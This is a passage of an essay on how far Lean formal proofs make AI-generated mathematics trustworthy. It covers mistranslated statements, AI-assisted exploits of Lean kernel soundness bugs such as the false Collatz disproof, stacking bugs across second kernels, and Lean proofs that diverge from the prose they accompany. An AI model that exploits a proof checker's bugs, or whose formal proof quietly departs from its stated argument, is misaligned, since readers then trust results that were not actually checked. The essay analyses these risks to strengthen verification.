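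Mathematicians found the discrepancy quickly. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a thread on the Lean forum, Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that the proof was correct but answered the easier question, and speculated that Erdős might have miswritten it. According to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Alexeev had said he believed the Lean statement was faithful to a strengthened form of the conjecture on the website. On this account, the translation was accurate and the error was in the English text. A grader working from that text would also have had to accept the same proof written in prose. The case therefore counts against trusting any proof without checking that it solves the intended problem, and only partly against Lean.

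### OpenAI's 722 papers

A much larger test came on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 mathematical problems. Buzzard writes that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, which would be about 325. Later in the essay he refers to 290 theorems with Lean code. He doesn't explain the difference, but the first figure probably counts papers and the second theorems. OpenAI published nearly two papers per problem, so several papers could share a theorem and its code.

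For around 38 of the 290 theorems, or 13%, the Lean code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality. The main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive, but it is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the Lean code covered every main result, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily believe that a machine had checked its main result.

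Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer noted in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Buzzard wrote that by mid-November people had still not checked the statements systematically, though he had no reason to expect them to fail.

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers within a day, none of which had Lean code. This is only weak evidence in favour of formal proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, in a paper on which the other two depended. More than half of the 722 papers had no Lean code, so a single error could easily have been in one of them by chance. Leech and colleagues count 14 more papers that needed repairs, but don't say how many of those had Lean code.

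Checking a statement can itself be a large job. In an open proposal to state the Hodge conjecture in Lean, the statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked those for the exceptional "sporadic" groups. He thinks the best evidence for the statement being right is that Axiom's system could prove it. That is reasonable up to a point, since an accidental error in the definitions would probably make such a delicate theorem false. But a proof is weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

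Rerunning the proof can also be difficult. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The IMO proofs are far easier to check. ByteDance's longest proof is 4,000 lines, and even the definitions for the game in Problem 5 are far shorter than those for the finite simple groups.

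### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Even with the right statement, a reader relies on the kernel, a program that can have bugs. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample.

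Kumar had made the file with AI assistance, it contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it, but the proof was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the proof exploited a missing check in how the kernel handles one complicated kind of data type. On July 28 Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of `False`, from which Lean can derive any theorem. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported it.

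Lean users who worry about such bugs can check a proof with a second kernel. The main one is nanoda, a separate program that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language, Rust. Kumar's file passed nanoda too, but only in a version about a week old. That version had an unrelated bug that had already been fixed in the current one, and the file exploited both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

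Lean also offers comparator, a tool for checking proofs from untrusted sources. It compares the submitted theorem with a trusted copy of the statement, checks which axioms the proof uses, and runs the kernel on the proof separately from the code that produced it. Lean uses it to verify entries on its leaderboard. Patrick Hulin found an earlier kernel bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean fixed it on July 22 (Lean, 2026). Comparator would have stopped an exploit of that bug, but it could not stop Kumar's exploit because the final check still relied on the faulty kernel. Lean (2026) therefore recommends also using a current version of nanoda.

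Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, was unimpressed by this defence. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), he wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel missed. He compared adding a second checker to towing a spare car that then breaks down as well. He also argued that Lean's kernel does too much. Isabelle builds its recursive data types outside the kernel from a few basic axioms, so a mistake in building them cannot produce a contradiction.

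De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, weakens the first objection. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Paulson's second objection is stronger, since the Collatz bug was in the part of the kernel that he would move elsewhere. The episode also shows a limit of using two kernels. They protect well against accidental errors, because two teams are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place, but a person or model looking for bugs on purpose can search both programs and combine the bugs they find.

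So far this threat seems to come from people who set out to test Lean. The Collatz bug could be reached only by sending a declaration straight to the kernel, bypassing Lean's usual checks. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being explicitly told to. Nothing suggests that Aristotle or Seed-Prover tried to, and anyone can recheck their IMO proofs with a corrected kernel. For those problems, a Lean proof is better evidence of correctness than a mark that a few graders agreed on, although it cannot show how long the system took or how much help it had.

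### Checking the checkers

Some faults lie outside the kernel. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits published a nonsensical "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean appeared to mark as correct. Trail of Bits attributed this to a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and the next version fixed it. A check mark on the screen is therefore weaker evidence than an exported proof rechecked with separate software.

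Lean has since made rechecking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that exports a project and checks it again in a sandbox, with an option to run four additional kernels. One of these, con-leche, comes with a proof of its own correctness. Anthropic's Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Joachim Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that con-leche's checking method cannot accept a false statement such as 1 = 2, assuming that set theory is consistent. That rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz file. The extra check is also fast, taking about 100 seconds for all of Mathlib.

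A reader still has to trust the official kernel once, because it checked con-leche's correctness proof. A bug in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also cause a wrong verdict. To reduce that risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, which has a different compiler, and proved that the translation follows the same checking method. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Lean users turned to con-leche to check it.

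Wrong statements may be the more common problem in practice. Buzzard recommends checking that the statement matches the paper, the code compiles, it uses only the expected axioms, and a second kernel accepts the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of the 26 Lean files behind its own pages using these checks. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the site went beyond what the files proved.

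## Are formal methods the route to trustworthy research mathematics?

An olympiad grader has an agreed marking scheme and usually already knows a solution. Someone checking a new research theorem has neither, and the proof can be too long for anyone to read in full. If Lean makes mathematics more trustworthy, it should help most in research, which is also where the companies that build formal provers make their largest claims.

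### What the companies expect

Harmonic calls its aim "mathematical superintelligence". Its early progress update, *One month in*, describes the long-term goal as solving advanced research problems and "verifying all of the world's reasoning".

Harmonic's founders, Tudor Achim and Vlad Tenev, gave their reasons in *Mathematical Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Achim said that the company began in 2023 with a thought experiment about someone asking an AI model, ten years later, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. He expected 100,000 pages that "you might as well throw in the trash", because they would probably contain a mistake and nobody could take them in. He argued that a formal proof would be both trustworthy and digestible. He considers the debate between formal and informal mathematics "settled" in favour of formal, though he grants that informal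 methods help in training.

Achim also expects that by 2030 AI will supply consistent theories for anything that can be posed mathematically, including perhaps five rival theories that unify quantum mechanics and general relativity. Physicists would then need experiments to choose between them. Lean can confirm that a theory's conclusions follow from its assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe nature.

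ByteDance's case for Lean is narrower and mostly about training. Ken Ono, Axiom's founding mathematician, told Axios that the company wants to publish journal papers that pair a readable proof with a machine-checked one.

The rival view is that finding the argument is the hard part, that general-purpose models do it best in prose, and that Lean is useful at most for checking the proof afterwards. OpenAI's decision to decline a formal contest in 2025 fits this view, as does Google DeepMind's switch from AlphaProof in 2024 to a prose model in 2025, which Tenev himself brought up. The 2026 results give some support to both sides.

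| Result | How the argument was found | How it was checked |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős Problem 728 (January) | GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle | Lean, then a human write-up |
| Nine Erdős problems and 44 conjectures on integer sequences (May) | Google DeepMind's agent, searching in Lean | Lean, during the search |
| Unit distances (May) | An internal OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians |
| Zeros of the zeta function (August) | A research version of Claude | Two mathematicians, and Lean in parallel |
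| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (September) | A swarm of OpenAI agents | About 230,000 lines of Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis (November) | Levent Alpöge with Claude | About 17 million lines of Lean |
| VP ≠ VNP (November) | Claude, and separately OpenAI | About 73,000 and 440,000 lines of Lean |

### Theorems found by searching in Lean

Google DeepMind's agent is the clearest case of Lean being used in the discovery itself. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) reports that the agent solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of integer sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem.

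In the search described in *OEIS Open* (2026), the agent keeps a population of proof sketches, Lean files that compile but may still contain `sorry`. A Gemini model revises one sketch over several turns, using Lean's messages. It can pass a single subgoal to AlphaProof, which searches through individual proof steps, as Aristotle does. The agent stores AlphaProof's results to avoid repeating work, and stops when a sketch has no `sorry` left and passes a final validation. A general-purpose model therefore writes the sketches, but it uses Lean's feedback from the start.

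Axiom's system, AxiomProver, translates a problem from ordinary language into Lean and searches for a proof. By May 2026, five journals had accepted papers based on its proofs. Ono told Axios that the system had sometimes worked alone on an open problem for about 24 hours and returned a complete proof.

*Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) also credits AxiomProver with proving Fel's conjecture, which is about the algebraic relations among the generators of a numerical semigroup. For example, the amounts payable with coins worth 3 and 5 form a numerical semigroup whose generators are 3 and 5. It contains every whole number except 1, 2, 4 and 7.

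These results show that formal search can produce new, publishable mathematics. But none of them is nearly as famous as the problems that general-purpose models solved later in the year.

### Erdős Problem 728

In January 2026, Kevin Barreto used GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle to solve Erdős Problem 728. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro produced the proofs of several Erdős problems that month and Aristotle formalized them.

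Problem 728 concerns how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. The proof shows that, for any two positive constants C₁ < C₂, this quantity lies between C₁ log n and C₂ log n for infinitely many choices of a, b and n.

In the argument, n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. The condition is then that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m), where C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x. For m = 5, C(10, 5) is 252, or 2² × 3² × 7. With k = 2, C(7, 2) is 21, which divides 252. With k = 3, C(8, 3) is 56, or 2³ × 7, which doesn't divide 252 because it has one more factor of 2 than 252 does.

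So the proof needs a number m for which C(2m, m) has many small prime factors. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times a prime p divides C(2m, m) equals the number of carries when m is added to itself in base p. For example, 5 is 101 in base 2, and 101 + 101 = 1010 takes two carries, which matches the factor of 2² in C(10, 5) = 252. A digit of at least half the base always causes a carry, so m should have many large digits in every small prime base. Also, no number from m + 1 to m + k may be divisible by an unusually high power of a small prime. A counting argument shows that, for large M, some m between M and 2M meets all these conditions.

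*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* notes that its proof strategy is close to earlier work by Erdős and by Carl Pomerance, and Liu describes the problem as "open but minor". The theorem is modest, and a general-purpose model supplied the argument.

Lean was still valuable here because most AI solutions to Erdős problems are wrong or don't address the intended problem. *LeanMarathon* (2026) cites an earlier Google DeepMind study in which only 13 of 200 graded candidate solutions (6.5%) were "meaningfully correct". Requiring a Lean proof would remove the wrong ones without taking up an expert's time, though it would not remove correct answers to a trivial reading of the problem, as with Problem 124.

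### Discovery in prose, then Lean

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function that matter for the distribution of primes lie on one vertical line. Before 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of these zeros lie on it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude raised the figure to 67.2%.

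Claude first tried 650 ideas, and none worked. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran numerical checks, refereed one another's work and proved the result again from scratch. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians validated the paper while Claude and another employee produced a Lean version. Anthropic doesn't say how long the formalization took. The formalization added assurance, but the discovery didn't depend on it.

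In September, OpenAI followed with a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It proved that, under a suitable outside force, a fluid's speed in these equations can become infinite in a finite time. Scientific American reported that the proof's certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness".

That assurance does not extend to the written proof. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not match its prose proof. A model that translates an argument into Lean can repair or replace steps, which leaves the argument people read unchecked. This is a serious problem for Ono's plan to pair papers with formal proofs, unless someone also confirms that the two match.

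Lean also cannot settle who deserves credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denied this. In November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a proof for fluids with no outside force, along with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu notes that they had not yet released the proof's numerical part, so outsiders could not recheck the whole argument.

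### When people can do the checking

Some of the year's results did not need Lean. The unit-distance problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Four points allow at most five such pairs, in two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and in May an internal OpenAI model disproved this with a construction from algebraic number theory. Nine mathematicians verified the proof and wrote an explanation of it. According to Liu, many mathematicians consider the proof worthy of a top journal.

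Expert review works when an argument is short enough to read and important enough for nine experts to spend time on it. It can be slow when a proof is much longer. On November 20 the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Torres reports that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people using AI models had reported problems.

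AI readers may therefore become a serious alternative to Lean. Liu describes OSVerify, a system in which one agent flags possible errors in a prose proof and another checks whether they are real. It found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. In another test, three AI systems reviewed a number theory paper over 12 rounds without finding an error, and OSVerify then found one. Liu works on such systems and selected the examples. The second test also illustrates a weakness of AI review. Although an error that a model finds can be confirmed, a model that finds none may have missed something.

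### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

Also on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as Lean code. He had worked on it with Claude for months, guiding it repeatedly. Torres reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published no conventional paper.

This is close to Achim's thought experiment, but it came after three years instead of ten, and the output was even longer. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, so it was not thrown away. Dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independent checkers had accepted the exported proof. The statement was also unusually safe, because experts had already vetted it as part of Mathlib. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly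 that statement.

No group of human readers could have done this in a day, or perhaps at all. The proof is therefore the best evidence for Harmonic's claim that very long AI proofs can be trusted only if they are formal. It is much weaker evidence for specialized formal provers, since Alpöge used a general-purpose model. It is less clear how much Lean's responses steered that model during those months.

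Three days later Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI released its own less than four hours later. The theorem compares two formulas for a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas have many more terms for larger tables, but there is a fast way to compute the determinant. The new proofs show that there is no fast way to compute the permanent using only additions and multiplications.

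Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations for large n, where c is a positive constant. This grows faster than any polynomial, because a polynomial such as n⁵ equals 2^(5 log n) (with logarithms in base 2), and (log n)^(4/3) eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of log n. OpenAI's bound is slightly weaker, with 5/4 in place of 4/3.

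Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that an internal version of Claude found the argument, wrote the 70-page paper and produced the Lean proof. No human mathematician had checked it at the time of release. OpenAI's Lean proof of the same theorem is 440,000 lines long, about six times the length of Claude's (新智元, *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了*, 2026). Because the two companies used separate code, a mistranslated statement or a kernel bug is unlikely to explain either result.

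Before those two proofs appeared, Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, observed that several AI results had needed to be retracted, but none with a Lean certificate. The record favours Lean, though it is short, since most of these results were only a few months old.

### Whether specialists keep an advantage

Investors valued two of the specialists, Axiom and Harmonic, at $1.6 billion and $1.45 billion in early 2026, according to Axios. But Anthropic and OpenAI now produce very large amounts of Lean code without specializing in it. One example is Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

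Axiom provides the strongest evidence that formal methods can make research mathematics trustworthy. It formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The original proof is spread over thousands of journal pages. Axiom's prover, AxiomProver, also leads the lean-eval leaderboard. On the 2025 Putnam competition, however, AxiomProver and the open-source Numina-Lean-Agent both solved all 12 problems, and Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 11.

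The evidence on Aristotle is less favourable. *LeanMarathon* tested a research system on two papers about Erdős problems. The system formalized all seven target theorems, while Aristotle failed on both papers after tens of hours. This is a small test from June 2026, run by a competing project. By contrast, the general-purpose GPT-5.6 Sol solved every IMO 2026 problem in Lean using only Meta's simple program.

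Specialists may do better by selling verification than by competing to find proofs. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Tenev cited a web browser of about 1.5 million lines, written by AI agents, that nobody will read closely enough to find every security flaw. Harmonic expanded into software and chip verification in October 2026. Customers there need assurance about code they already have, so having the best model for discovering theorems matters less. General-purpose models could also compete for this work.

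### Correct proofs that explain little

Achim had thrown away the imagined 100,000 pages because they might hide a mistake and because they would be hard to take in. Lean removed the first worry, but 17 million lines of code are no easier to take in than that much prose. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them, and put the Riemann proof last.

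Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page draft guide written with three AI systems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright, so readers still have to rely on the Lean code for the central part of the argument.

Problem 728 needed similar work on a much smaller scale. Nat Sothanaphan rewrote the Lean proof as 14 lemmas and matched them to the code. One lemma is included only because the Lean file uses it; the prose argument doesn't need it. Other people searched the literature for related results. This work showed mathematicians where the idea came from and how much of it was new, though it did not make the theorem more certain.

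Prose does not guarantee understanding either. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the difficulty of finding approximate solutions. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The proof of VP ≠ VNP was easier to follow. A day after its release, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow outlined the strategy in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The proof splits into two cases, one using matrix rank and the other using diagonalization, a classic technique in his field.

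Lean can also help people work towards an explanation, because they can simplify a proof more safely when the kernel rechecks every cut. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to simplify the proof of Problem 728. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, rewrote the Riemann proof in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein confirmed that the theorem statements were identical and that six kernels accepted the new version.

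A shorter proof may still teach mathematicians less than solving the problem themselves would have. Tao raised this worry about Navier–Stokes a few days before OpenAI's announcement. He did not expect an answer to change weather forecasting, because engineers already simulate fluids well. Much of the problem's value lay in preparing the field's next advances, and he feared that a mostly AI-generated solution would spoil it for that purpose.
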